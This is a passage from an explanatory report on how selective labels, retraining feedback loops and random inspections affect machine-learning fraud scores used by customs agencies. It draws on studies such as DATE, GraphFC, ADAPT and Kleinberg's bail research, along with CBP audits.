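The hit rate is 10 percent, which is an accurate estimate of group A's fraud rate. But customs has found only about 8 percent of the 600 frauds, and two-thirds of all fraud is in group B, where it has never inspected a shipment. Its records would look the same if B contained no fraud or if every shipment in B were fraudulent. A model trained on these inspections will still give B's shipments a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such a score as extrapolation, which may or may not be correct. If the model ignored the group and applied A's rate to B, it would estimate B's risk at twice its true level.

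A strict cutoff on a risk score also leaves some shipments without labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who sees an outcome only when a model's score reaches a threshold. If customs replaced officers' judgment with such a rule and followed it exactly, hidden cues would no longer distort the labels, because the score uses only recorded features. However, shipments below the threshold would never be inspected, so the agency would learn nothing about them.

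### How this differs from rare fraud, wrong labels and drift

Several other problems can also make a fraud model inaccurate, and they need different solutions.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Would inspecting every shipment perfectly solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | Uninspected shipments have no known outcome | Yes |
| Rare fraud | Even complete records contain few frauds to learn from | No |
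| Wrong labels | The recorded result differs from the truth | Only if officers also record every result correctly |
| Concept drift | Old results no longer describe current trade | No, though the agency would notice the change sooner |

Missing and wrong labels are easy to confuse when a database uses 0 for both. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a recorded fraud as certain but a 0 as unknown, since the auditor may have missed the fraud or never looked. If p is the true chance of fraud and η is the chance that a fraud goes unrecorded, then

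chance of a recorded fraud = (1 − η) × p

The method assumes that η is the same for every case. If so, missed frauds lower every estimated probability by the same proportion and don't change the ranking. But in the two-group example, customs records a quarter of the frauds in A and none in B, so a model with a single η would estimate that B had no fraud.

### Weighting by the chance of inspection

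If every kind of shipment has some chance of inspection, the agency can correct for uneven selection by weighting its results. Suppose customs instead inspects 400 shipments from A and 100 from B, choosing at random within each group. It finds about 40 frauds in A and 5 in B, a hit rate of 9 percent. Each inspected shipment in A represents 5 shipments, and each one in B represents 80:

estimated frauds = 40 × 5 + 5 × 80 = 600

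This matches the true total, but the estimate depends heavily on a few inspections. If officers happened to find 3 frauds in B, the estimate would drop to 440, and if they found 7, it would rise to 760. Under the original plan, B's shipments had no chance of inspection, so weighting could not correct for their absence.

Weighting also requires selection on observables. An agency usually has to estimate the chance of inspection from recorded features, and the weights will be wrong if officers relied on anything else that predicts fraud. The agency can partly check from the data whether every kind of shipment had a chance of inspection, but Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that the data can't directly confirm selection on observables.

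Ulichney and Coston's method uses selectively labeled data from one place to estimate how well a model will perform in another. A customs agency might want such an estimate before moving a risk score from one port to another. Suppose a type of shipment makes up 10 percent of imports at the old port and 30 percent at the new one, and the old port inspected 5 percent of them. Each inspected shipment of that type would get a weight of 3 × 20 = 60. The method combines these weights with a second model that predicts the first model's errors, so that a mistake in either the weights or the second model distorts the estimate less. In tests on hospital records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only the change of place or only the selective labels. The method assumes that shipments with the same features are equally risky at both ports, which might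 not be true if smugglers prefer one of them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' judgment as the label when a case has almost no chance of selection. They tested the idea on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. They labeled a call as negative if it had less than a 5 percent chance of investigation. This made little difference to measured performance on the real data, because staff were rarely that confident in dismissing a call. It helped much more in a partly artificial version of the data, where staff dismissed many calls and were right to do so.

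The approach assumes that experts are right about the types of cases they consistently pass over, which is a poor assumption for customs. An agency that opens 2 percent of containers leaves most of the rest closed because it lacks time, not because its officers are sure the contents are clean. A 5 percent cutoff would label most imports as honest, much as Laporte did in Dakar.

### Modeling the decision to inspect

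A selection model tries to account for the hidden cues themselves by using one equation for the decision to inspect and another for fraud. In a common version, the bivariate probit:

officers inspect if a·X + c·Z + u > 0

the shipment is fraudulent if b·X + v > 0

Here u stands for unrecorded reasons to inspect a shipment, and v for unrecorded reasons why it is fraudulent. If u and v tend to be high together, officers are spotting fraud that the recorded features don't reveal, and the model lowers its estimates of fraud for the shipments they didn't inspect. Economists have worked on such corrections since the 1970s. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) cites a 2024 study that applied this model to accounting fraud.

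The estimates are much more credible if the agency has a Z that changes the chance of inspection but is unrelated to fraud. The number of officers on duty might qualify, since more officers can open more containers, but not if smugglers time their shipments for days when the port is short of staff. The model also assumes a particular joint distribution for u and v, usually a bell-shaped one, and the agency can't check this assumption for shipments it never opened.

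Revelas and colleagues show that an insurer doesn't need such a correction if it picks claims using only past results and recorded features, and its equation for fraud has the right form. It can then fit the equation as though it had investigated claims at random. An equation with the right form lets the insurer apply what it learns from risky claims to safe ones. Customs could do the same for group B, but only by assuming that the equation still holds there. Revelas and colleagues' simulations also suggest that always investigating the most suspicious claims can prevent a model from ever learning the right equation, which becomes a bigger concern with repeated retraining.

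### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Another remedy relies on some officers inspecting more than others. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned shipments. One opens 200 and finds 30 frauds. The other opens 100 and finds 18. To test a model, researchers can keep the 100 of the first officer's 200 inspections that the model scores highest. If those contain 24 frauds, the first officer and the model together have found more fraud than the second officer did with the same number of inspections. The researchers know every outcome they need because the first officer opened all 200 shipments.

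Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction, and Kleinberg and colleagues used it on New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Different judges in the same courthouse and period received similar cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and missed court appearances were 9.9 percent lower. If the most lenient fifth had jailed the same number of extra defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, missed appearances would have been 20.1 percent lower.

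The comparison requires that each officer get a similar mix of cases, which would not happen at a port that sends all chemicals to its chemicals expert. It also requires that officers be about equally good at using unrecorded cues. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model on defendants released by the most lenient judges and using it to predict the behavior of those released by stricter ones. The predictions were accurate on average, so the lenient judges did not seem to have unusual insight. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that comparing decision-makers may yield only a range of possible answers if they differ in how they use unrecorded cues.

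Contraction is less informative for customs than for bail. Releasing a defendant reveals the outcome, and the lenient judges released more than four-fifths of their defendants. A customs officer learns the outcome by inspecting, and even the strictest officer may inspect only a small share of shipments. In the example, contraction shows how well the model ranks the 200 shipments the first officer chose to inspect, but it gives no information about the 800 that officer did not inspect.

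### Reporting a range

An agency can also leave the missing outcomes unknown and calculate the range of possible fraud totals. In the original two-group example, group A contains an estimated 200 frauds and group B could contain anywhere from 0 to 8,000. The 50 frauds that customs found are therefore between 0.6 and 25 percent of the total.

Assuming that B is no riskier than A narrows this range. B then contains at most 800 frauds, and customs has found between 5 and 25 percent of the total, a range that includes the true figure of about 8 percent. But the assumption also implies that moving inspections from A to B would never raise the expected hit rate, and whether it would is one of the things the agency would want to find out.

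*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a general version of this approach. Researchers set a limit on how much selected and unselected cases with the same features can differ, then calculate the resulting range for a model's performance. The limit has to come from knowledge of the field or from a comparison such as the one between judges. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that a better algorithm can sometimes be found even without such a limit. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the new algorithm is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

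Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court appearances by 24.7 percent without jailing more people. The algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so they had to estimate how many of those defendants would miss court, and they tested a range of assumptions. In the worst case they considered, everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, and the algorithm would still have achieved 58.3 percent of the estimated reduction.

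### Whether uninspected declarations can help

Customs has declarations for the shipments it doesn't open, and *GraphFC* tests whether a model can learn from them. It links each shipment to its importer and its tariff code in a graph, so shipments that share either one are connected, even if officers inspected only some of them.

The model works in several steps:

1. It trains 100 boosted trees on the inspected shipments, as DATE does, and describes every shipment by the leaves it reaches.
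2. Each importer and tariff code collects information from its shipments, then passes a summary back to them. An attention formula decides how much weight each link gets.
3. Before using the fraud labels again, the model adjusts its parameters so that linked points have similar numerical descriptions and unlinked ones differ.
4. It then trains on the inspected shipments to predict both fraud and extra revenue.

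If an importer of cables has one inspected shipment and 50 uninspected ones, the model can use all 51 to represent the importer's next container. Including uninspected shipments is especially useful for new importers, because the model can still draw on other shipments with the same tariff code.

*GraphFC* uses data from three countries, called A, B and C, which are unrelated to the two groups above. It keeps the labels for 5 percent of past shipments and hides the rest. The table shows the share of frauds each model would catch if 5 percent of new shipments were inspected.

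| Country | DATE, 5% of labels | GraphFC, 5% of labels | GraphFC, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9% | 11.8% | 22.2% |
| B | 11.5% | 40.5% | 80.1% |
| C | 24.9% | 28.2% | 31.0% |

The improvement of up to 252 percent claimed in the abstract comes from country B, where recall rose from 11.5 to 40.5 percent. In country A, the main version of GraphFC did slightly worse than DATE, though another version reached 15.2 percent. Country B also had by far the most new importers. Nearly half of the importers in its test data did not appear in the training data.

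Much of the gain in country B came from the graph design. Trained without uninspected shipments, GraphFC caught 29.8 percent of the frauds, and adding them raised this to 40.6 percent in that comparison. With all the labels, the model caught about twice as many frauds.

The researchers chose the 5 percent of labels at random, so they tested a shortage of labels but not selective labeling. Every kind of shipment was equally likely to keep its label, and officers' hidden cues didn't affect the choice. A more realistic test would keep labels selectively, as an agency does, for instance only for the shipments that an older score ranked highest.

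Similarity between shipments can't replace a missing inspection result, because identical declarations can come with very different amounts of fraud. In the two-group example, B's importers could have filed the same forms even if their fraud rate were 50 percent instead of 5 percent. GraphFC could pass information from A to B through a shared importer or tariff code, but this relies on the assumption that linked shipments carry similar risks. A company might declare its cables honestly and undervalue its clothing. If officers inspected only the cables, the links would make the clothing look safer than it is.

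A related method, prediction-powered inference, uses a model's predictions for all cases and corrects them using the model's errors on labeled ones. Suppose a model predicts that 4 percent of shipments are fraudulent, but officers find fraud in 6 percent of a random sample for which the model also predicted 4 percent. The estimate for all shipments rises to 6 percent. If officers instead chose the sample using cues the model doesn't have and found fraud in 12 percent, the same correction would give 12 percent, which is far too high. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested this kind of problem with housing data by making expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, and none of the methods it tried remained valid.

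### Testing a new score on old inspections

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a new score is better than the old one. Suppose the old score selected 500 shipments last month, and officers found 50 frauds, a hit rate of 10 percent. A new score would also have selected 500, but officers opened only 150 of those. If 30 of the 150 were fraudulent, the new score's hit rate on the opened shipments is 20 percent, twice the old score's rate. But the other 350 have no labels, so its hit rate on all 500 could be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the 350 were fraudulent, to 76 percent, if all of them were.

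The general problem, described in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), is that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. Adding more past inspections doesn't solve this, and neither does high accuracy on them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, even a very accurate model could not improve on their decisions.

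Old records are more useful when the agency plans only to drop some of its inspections. If it inspects 20 percent of shipments and wants to cut this to 10 percent, it can apply a new score to its past inspections and count the frauds the score would have missed, because officers opened all of those shipments. It can't test a score this way if the score would also select shipments that officers left closed. The African countries that inspect nearly everything can therefore test almost any selection rule on their existing records, but they will lose this ability for new trade once they inspect less.

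## How retraining on selected inspections can make a score worse

An agency that retrains its risk score on new inspection results creates a feedback loop, because the score helped choose which goods were inspected. In a simulation based on one African country's records, a model retrained this way eventually recovered little more of the missing duty than random inspections would have. In two other countries, the same procedure did almost no harm.

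### How the loop works

A weekly cycle has four steps:

1. The agency trains a model on its past inspection results.
2. The model scores the week's new declarations.
3. Officers inspect the highest-scoring ones, say the top 10 percent.
4. The agency adds the results to the training data and starts again.

An estimated fraud rate that is too high leads to inspections that correct it, but one that is too low can last indefinitely because officers stop checking those shipments. Suppose 10 percent of cable shipments and 20 percent of clothing shipments are fraudulent, and officers have time to inspect only one of the two groups. If their first 20 inspections of clothing turn up 1 fraud, a simple model will put clothing's fraud rate at 5 percent. Officers will then inspect only cables, keep finding fraud in about 10 percent of them, and never learn that clothing is worse. If the first 20 inspections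 instead turn up 8 frauds, the model will put the rate at 40 percent. Officers will then inspect clothing, and the results will soon bring the estimate down to about 20 percent.

Inspecting every shipment perfectly would break the loop, because the score would no longer decide which shipments get labels.

### An urn model from policing

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied the same loop in software that decides where to send police. They use an urn in which red balls represent area A and black balls represent area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same color. Otherwise it goes back alone. The share of red balls is the model's estimate of A's share of crime.

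Even if the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn does not tend toward an even split. The long-run share of visits to A is random, and its average equals A's share of the starting balls. If A starts with 3 balls and B with 1, A will get 75 percent of the visits on average.

Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. If n is the number of balls for an area and λ is the chance that a visit finds a crime, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

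n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. When each area has half the balls, B gets 52.4 percent of the new ones, which matches its share of crime. But once B has 60 percent of the balls, it gets 62.3 percent of the new ones. B's share keeps growing, and in the long run nearly every visit goes there.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the findings. If officers go to A 90 percent of the time, the method discards 90 percent of the crimes they find there and only 10 percent of those they find in B. On average, this has the same effect as weighting each finding in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit. In simulations with drug crime data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to an area that should have received 57 percent of them, while the corrected urn settled near the right share. Adding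 crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Customs differs from the urn in ways that can make the loop better or worse. Ensign and colleagues want police visits to be proportional to crime, whereas a customs agency mainly wants to find fraud. If the rates never changed, the agency would maximize its hit rate by sending every inspection to the 11 percent group. The urn also chooses at random, so neither area ever loses all chance of a visit. A customs agency that inspects only the top scores can settle on the worse group, as in the clothing example. It can't fix this by weighting, because the other group has no inspections to weight.

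A customs model also has more information than the urn, which records only crimes found. It learns from clean inspections too, and can apply what it learns about one importer to others with similar goods and prices. This should weaken the feedback loop. But DATE also flags importers with high rates of past violations, and it can't flag an importer on that basis if officers have never opened the importer's shipments.

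### A simulation in three countries

The most direct evidence from customs is a simulation by Kim and colleagues, published in final form in 2022. They took the nearly complete inspection records of countries M, N and T and hid the results that a more selective agency would not have had.

They began with one month of complete labels, then cut the inspection rate by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10 percent, where it stayed for the rest of the records. The records covered four years in M and five in N and T. Each week they retrained DATE on the items selected so far. One version, called "score only" here, selected only the items with the highest fraud scores. A mixed version selected 90 percent of its items that way and the other 10 percent at random. The random inspections are a form of exploration, which means inspecting some shipments to learn from the results rather than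 because fraud is expected.

The table shows each version's normalized revenue, its share of what a perfect selector would have recovered. The figures are averages over 13 weeks.

| Country | Random only | Score only | 90% score, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 7.9% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 10.0% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 11.1% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the score-only version did only slightly better than random inspection. Choosing a tenth of the inspections at random multiplied its revenue by 3.6.

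The gains in M and N are too small to rely on. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for them, and in N the mixed version's normalized precision was slightly lower, at 87.9 percent compared with 88.2 percent. In the similar simulation by Mai and colleagues, which used XGBoost instead of DATE, exploration didn't help in either country. But XGBoost also failed in T, where its normalized precision without exploration was 9.6 percent over the last six months, compared with 10.0 percent for random selection. So the failure in T wasn't specific to DATE, although both studies used the same country's records.

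### Why the score failed in country T

A shortage of labels can seriously weaken a fraud model. *GraphFC* found that DATE and XGBoost performed reasonably well in one country until fewer than about 30 percent of past shipments had labels, then got much worse. But a shortage can't explain the gap in T, because the two versions inspected different sets of items but the same number, 410,949.

The score-only version inspected items from only 1,392 importers, about 1 percent of the 133,000 in the data. The mixed version's exploration covered 41,100 items from 8,744 importers. With those results in its training data, DATE selected items from 7,944 importers.

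| Items selected by | Items | Importers | Fraud rate | Extra revenue per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed version's score, but not the score-only version | 216,935 | 7,547 | 36.4% | $1,882 |
| Both versions' scores | 152,914 | 1,216 | 21.7% | $782 |
| The score-only version alone | 255,221 | 785 | 5.9% | $138 |
| Exploration, but not the score-only version | 38,286 | 8,509 | 5.8% | $180 |

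Another 2,814 items, chosen by both exploration and the score-only version, are not in the table.

The 255,221 items that only the score-only version selected had a fraud rate of 5.9 percent, below the average of 8.2 percent for all of T's imports, so officers would have found more fraud by choosing items at random. The clean results should have lowered the scores of similar items. The model probably kept choosing them because its training data contained even less evidence of fraud elsewhere, so no other items scored higher.

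Exploration itself brought in only a little over 1 percent of the mixed version's revenue. Almost all the gain came from what DATE learned from it. One importer in T declared 59 items between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated officers inspected none of them. Then exploration selected a $478 item with $71 in unpaid tax. DATE later caught the same importer owing $774 on one item and $2,387 on another, while the score-only version never caught this importer. Kim and colleagues found 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud whose goods the mixed version inspected. The score-only version inspected goods from only 74 of them.

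This narrow selection of inspections did more harm as trade changed. For one group of clothing codes, two countries supplied most of T's imports in 2015, but a third had become the dominant source by 2019. A model retrained week after week on inspections of the same importers had little data on the new trade.

An agency in T's position might not have noticed the failure, because the score-only version's hit rate over the whole simulation was about 12 percent, still above the country's average fraud rate. Only the complete labels show that the mixed version reached about 28 percent with the same number of inspections.

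### Choosing what to explore

Kim and colleagues also tested whether an agency could learn more by choosing its exploratory inspections carefully. They compared random choice with three other methods.

BADGE is an existing method for choosing the items that would change the model most. It takes the model's best guess about an item, fraud or no fraud, and calculates how far the model's parameters would move if the model trained on that guess. An item with a fraud score of 0.95 would barely move them, because the score is already close to 1, the value for fraud, while an item with a score of 0.55 would move them much more. BADGE then picks items whose effects on the model differ from one another, so that officers don't open 50 nearly identical containers.

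bATE, which the researchers designed, gives extra weight to uncertain items and to those with high predicted revenue. It multiplies BADGE's measure by the logarithm of the predicted revenue and by

uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |fraud score − 0.5|

The uncertainty factor is 1 for a score of 0.5, 0.28 for a score of 0.9, and 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. The factor never reaches zero, so bATE can still pick an item that the model has wrongly scored near 0 or 1.

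gATE adds a check on the model itself. It uses bATE if DATE has recovered enough revenue on recent data, and otherwise chooses at random, partly in case importers have learned to exploit the model's predictions.

When exploration took up every inspection, the careful methods did far better than random choice. In T, bATE recovered 49.5 percent of a perfect selector's revenue, compared with 11.1 percent for random choice. When exploration took up only a tenth of inspections, the difference almost disappeared:

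| Method for the exploratory 10% | M | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| BADGE | 61.8% | 84.5% | 57.7% |
| bATE | 61.3% | 84.6% | 57.6% |
| gATE | 60.8% | 83.7% | 57.5% |

One reason is that the careful methods are also good at finding fraud directly. In a country where 8 percent of items are fraudulent, an item with a fraud score near 0.5 is probably much riskier than average. Choosing such items helps a lot when exploration has to find all the fraud, but in the mixed version DATE has already taken the most suspicious items. Exploration then mainly has to cover unfamiliar importers and goods, which random choice does well.

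Kim and colleagues advise agencies to start with random exploration, which needs no extra computing power. An agency also knows the probability of each random inspection, so it can use the results to estimate how much fraud it is missing.

### How far to trust the simulation

The importers in these records had faced nearly complete inspection, and they could not react when the researchers cut the rate to 10 percent in the simulation. Importers facing a real cut would probably notice, and some might cheat more or in new ways. The simulation therefore shows the effect of the retraining loop alone, without any deliberate evasion in response to the lower rate.

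The small initial training set may also have made failure more likely. The researchers gave DATE one month of complete labels, whereas a country that had inspected everything for years could train its first model on all of those results. That model would start with data on many more importers, though that data would still go out of date.

Unlike in the results from T, exploration lowered revenue in a test on one year of artificial declarations. The score-only version recovered 30.3 percent of the revenue a perfect selector would have, compared with 29.1 percent when a tenth of inspections were random. Kim and colleagues think a year is too short for exploration to increase revenue.

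The best share of inspections to devote to exploration varied widely. After 120 weeks, it was 1 percent in M and 30 percent in T. Mai and colleagues, using XGBoost and random exploration, found that the best share was 10 percent in T, 20 percent in a fourth country, C, and zero in M and N. The two studies used different models and measured performance at different times, and Mai and colleagues inspected only 2 percent of M's imports. The exact figures matter less than the range, because in Mai and colleagues' results for T, any share from 10 to 30 percent worked well, and inspecting only top scores or only random items was worse than any mixture.

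### What predicts a collapse

Concept drift is an obvious possible cause when a score gets worse. Mai and colleagues measured it by comparing each week's declarations with those of the previous four weeks. They represented each declaration as a point described by 16 numbers, then calculated how far the old points would have to move to match the new ones, which gave a drift score between 0 and 1.

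The drift score was about 0.3 in T and 0.15 in M. In C it rose from about 0.05 to 0.2 around 2018, just as the score-only version began to fall behind. The score-only version tended to do worse when drift was higher in both T (correlation −0.55) and C (−0.23). But N's drift score also ended near 0.2, and the score-only version did well there throughout. So drift may contribute to a collapse but not be enough to cause one by itself.

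Theory shows that a model can also get stuck when nothing changes. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study greedy systems, which always take the option that looks best. In their terms, the false 5 percent estimate for clothing is a decoy. If it were true, cables would be the right choice, and inspecting cables gives a 10 percent hit rate either way, so the results can't expose the mistake. Slivkins and colleagues prove that where a decoy exists, a greedy system can get stuck on it forever, though the chance may be very small. The system escapes only if it knows something that links the options. For example, if an agency knew that the two fraud rates added up to 30 percent, finding a 10 percent rate in cables would show that the rate in clothing was 20 percent.

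Greedy systems do better when their cases vary enough to make them explore by accident. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves this for a choice between two options, if a simple linear formula relates each case's features to its outcome. It also proposes a method, Greedy-First, that explores only after a test shows that the greedy choices are not varied enough. However, the standard version of this problem assumes that every choice produces a result to learn from. A customs agency gets no such result when it releases a shipment, so it can receive very varied goods and still learn about only a few importers.

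Greedy selection worked in a study of tax audits. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues used random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. After two years of purely random selection, their models chose 600 returns each year from more than 10,000. Greedy selection, which always audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, recovered $43.6 million, compared with $41.3 million when some picks were random. The difference was within the margin of error, but greedy selection showed no sign of collapse.

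Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the model and yearly changes in the mix of tax returns produced enough accidental exploration, but warn that this might not be enough with a larger population. Their data didn't follow individual taxpayers from year to year, so the model could not keep returning to the same people, as DATE did with importers in T. Greedy selection raised the most money, but its estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4 percent, compared with 6.1 percent when some picks were random.

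These results suggest that a collapse is more likely when trade is changing, when the model relies heavily on importers' identities and records, and when its first labels cover few importers. Only four countries have been tested, so nobody has shown how much each factor matters, and an agency can't yet tell in advance whether it resembles N or T.

### Adjusting the share over time

Mai and colleagues responded to this uncertainty with ADAPT, a method that resets the exploration share every week. The candidates are shares within 25 percentage points of the drift score. If the drift score is 0.3, for example, they run from 5 to 55 percent in steps of 5. ADAPT picks one at random, favoring shares that previously gave better hit rates than usual.

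The table shows normalized revenue over the last six months of each simulation. The best fixed share is the one that worked best over that period, which an agency could not have known beforehand.

| Country | Score only | Best fixed share | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28.8% | 37.7% (20% exploration) | 36.6% |
| T | 10.9% | 64.4% (10% exploration) | 56.5% |
| M | 96.6% | 96.6% (no exploration) | 88.6% |
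| N | 77.6% | 77.6% (no exploration) | 75.0% |

ADAPT reduced revenue by 8 percentage points in M and almost 3 in N, but it saved T from losing most of its revenue. Much of the benefit in T came from importers new to the system, from whom ADAPT recovered 13.2 percent of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1 percent for the score-only version.

Exploring at a fixed share might be nearly as good as ADAPT and much simpler. In T, 10 percent exploration beat ADAPT over the last six months, and in C it was the second-best fixed share after 2018. In M, ADAPT beat only 7 of the 11 fixed shares tested, so several fixed shares would have recovered more.

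The signals ADAPT relies on are also imperfect. Its drift score compares declarations, so it would miss a shift in cheating from some importers to others if their paperwork looked the same as before. The score can also trigger exploration when trade changes harmlessly, as it seems to have done in M. The hit rate falls as soon as officers explore more, but the benefits come weeks or months later, so a method that rewards good recent hit rates may explore too little.

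More exploration does not always reveal a change sooner. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulated sudden changes that affected only 1 percent of the possible cases, using mathematical test functions instead of trade data. In one test with a large change, its method took an average of 18 steps to detect the change at an exploration rate of 20 percent, and 25 steps at 80 percent.

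## Checking a score with random inspections and outside trade data

An agency can't tell from targeted inspections whether fraud is growing or its officers are finding more of it. In the 526 days after President Trump's second inauguration, CBP identified discrepancies in 323,677 shipments it had already released, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before, according to the White House. Higher tariffs may have led more importers to cheat, or CBP may have looked harder. To separate these explanations, an agency can inspect some shipments at random or compare its records with those of other countries.

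### What a random sample adds

In a random inspection, chance alone picks the shipment, and the agency knows the probability. The results therefore represent every shipment that chance could have picked, including those with low scores. If officers inspect n shipments at random and find fraud in a share p of them, the range

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

will contain the true fraud rate about 95 percent of the time. With 20 frauds in 1,000 inspections, p is 2 percent and the range runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 percent. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many inspections. The total number of shipments hardly matters if officers inspect only a small share of them, so 1,000 inspections are about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

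Random inspections of shipments a score did not select show how much fraud it misses. Suppose 100,000 shipments arrive, the score selects 5,000, and officers find 1,000 frauds among them. They then inspect 1,000 of the other 95,000 at random and find 10 frauds. That 1 percent rate implies about 950 missed frauds, so the score catches roughly half of all fraud. Because the estimate depends on only 10 cases, the true share could plausibly be from 40 to 72 percent. Inspecting more high-scoring shipments would barely narrow that range.

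Missing duty is harder to estimate than the number of frauds, because a few large cases can make up most of the total. If nine of the 10 frauds cost $500 each and the tenth cost $50,000, the estimate is about $5.2 million. If officers had happened to draw an honest shipment instead of the large fraud, the estimate would have been about $430,000. Sampling valuable shipments at a higher, known rate and weighting the results reduces these swings.

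Random checks can also test officers' judgment. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) describes a government department that regularly surveys passengers after its officers have chosen whom to screen. In one survey, the officers' selection was only 1.3 times as efficient as random sampling, so if screening 1,000 random passengers found 10 with violations, screening 1,000 chosen by officers would find 13.

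### Common fraud and rare threats

Random inspection is a poor way to measure very rare violations. If one shipment in 100,000 contains a threat, the chance that 10,000 random inspections will find at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

| True rate | Expected findings in 10,000 random inspections | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 200 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
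| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |

Customs would need about 300,000 inspections to have a 95 percent chance of finding a threat this rare. Even if 10,000 inspections find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

Officers looking for a rare threat do better with specific information. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) gives the example of a credible tip that one of the 5,000 containers on a ship holds illicit material. Opening containers in random order would take about 2,500 inspections on average. If risk profiles correctly put half the probability on 100 of the containers, officers who opened those first would have a 50 percent chance of finding the material within 100 inspections, compared with 2 percent for a random search. But random inspections can't show whether the profiles are correct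 when the threat is this rare, which is one reason agencies use mock shipments despite their limits.

### Random inspection at CBP

GAO recommended in 2004 that CBP compare the results of random inspections with those of inspections prompted by the Automated Targeting System (ATS). Stana's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006), a GAO statement to a Senate subcommittee, reported that CBP planned to examine 30,000 randomly selected shipments that fiscal year to check supply chain security. But CBP still could not make the comparison because it had no system that could combine the results with those of its targeted inspections. An outside review in 2005 had also failed to evaluate the overall effectiveness of ATS, for lack of suitable systems.

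The comparison would have been useful mainly for fairly common problems. A sample of 30,000 shipments has only about a 26 percent chance of including a threat that occurs in one shipment per 100,000.

In 2015 CBP set a performance target for its security rules. But GAO found in 2017 that CBP could not assess how effective its trade enforcement was because it had not set targets for it.

CBP has estimated the rate of compliance with trade law from random samples. In fiscal year 2012, the rate fell for a second year, to 96.46 percent, below the goal of 98 percent. CBP attributed the decline to importers' classification errors, according to CSCB's *CBP Reports Decline in Compliance, Supply Chain Security Measures*. If CBP measured compliance the same way each year, the share of imports that broke the rules roughly tripled between 2010 and 2012, from 1.1 to 3.5 percent.

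CBP still estimates lost revenue from a statistical sample of entry summaries, the forms on which importers calculate the duty they owe. Its staff review the sampled forms and record both underpayments and overpayments. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *CBP Needs to Improve its Accountability of Merchandise Transported In-Bond* (2026) found that this sample leaves out an important group of shipments.

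An importer owes duty on goods moving "in-bond" through the United States only if they enter the American market. The goods generally have 30 days to reach their destination port and, if they are being exported, another 15 days to leave the country. When a shipment goes missing, CBP may presume that it entered the market illegally. But such a shipment has no entry summary, so it can't appear in the sample. CBP's separate program for measuring in-bond compliance also left out overdue shipments.

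CBP could not reliably say how many shipments were overdue. Its reports for fiscal year 2020 listed 1.23 million overdue records. After CBP corrected the software, the reports listed 736,848, and the number shown as not having reached their destination port fell from 516,080 to zero. The auditors still doubted the reports, and CBP agreed to study how much revenue was at risk.

A random sample represents only the list it is drawn from. If the container of cables landed in Los Angeles, supposedly on its way to Mexico, and was diverted to a warehouse in Arizona, even a perfect review of every entry summary would miss it.

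### Korea's use of random selection

Han and Ireland (2013), in *Performance measurement of the KCS customs selectivity system*, studied how the Korea Customs Service selects shipments, including by rules, by officers and at random. Random selection is a baseline for judging the other methods. If random inspections had a hit rate of 2 percent, rules 6 percent and officers 8 percent, the rules would be three times as good as chance and the officers four times as good. The comparison is fair only if all the methods choose from the same shipments. If officers choose after the rules have taken the obvious cases, an 8 percent hit rate understates their skill.

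Korea opened a targeting center in 2017 and started an AI risk management project in 2018, according to WCO News' *Managing E-Commerce*. In slides from 2025, the Korea Customs Service still lists random selection alongside rules and AI.

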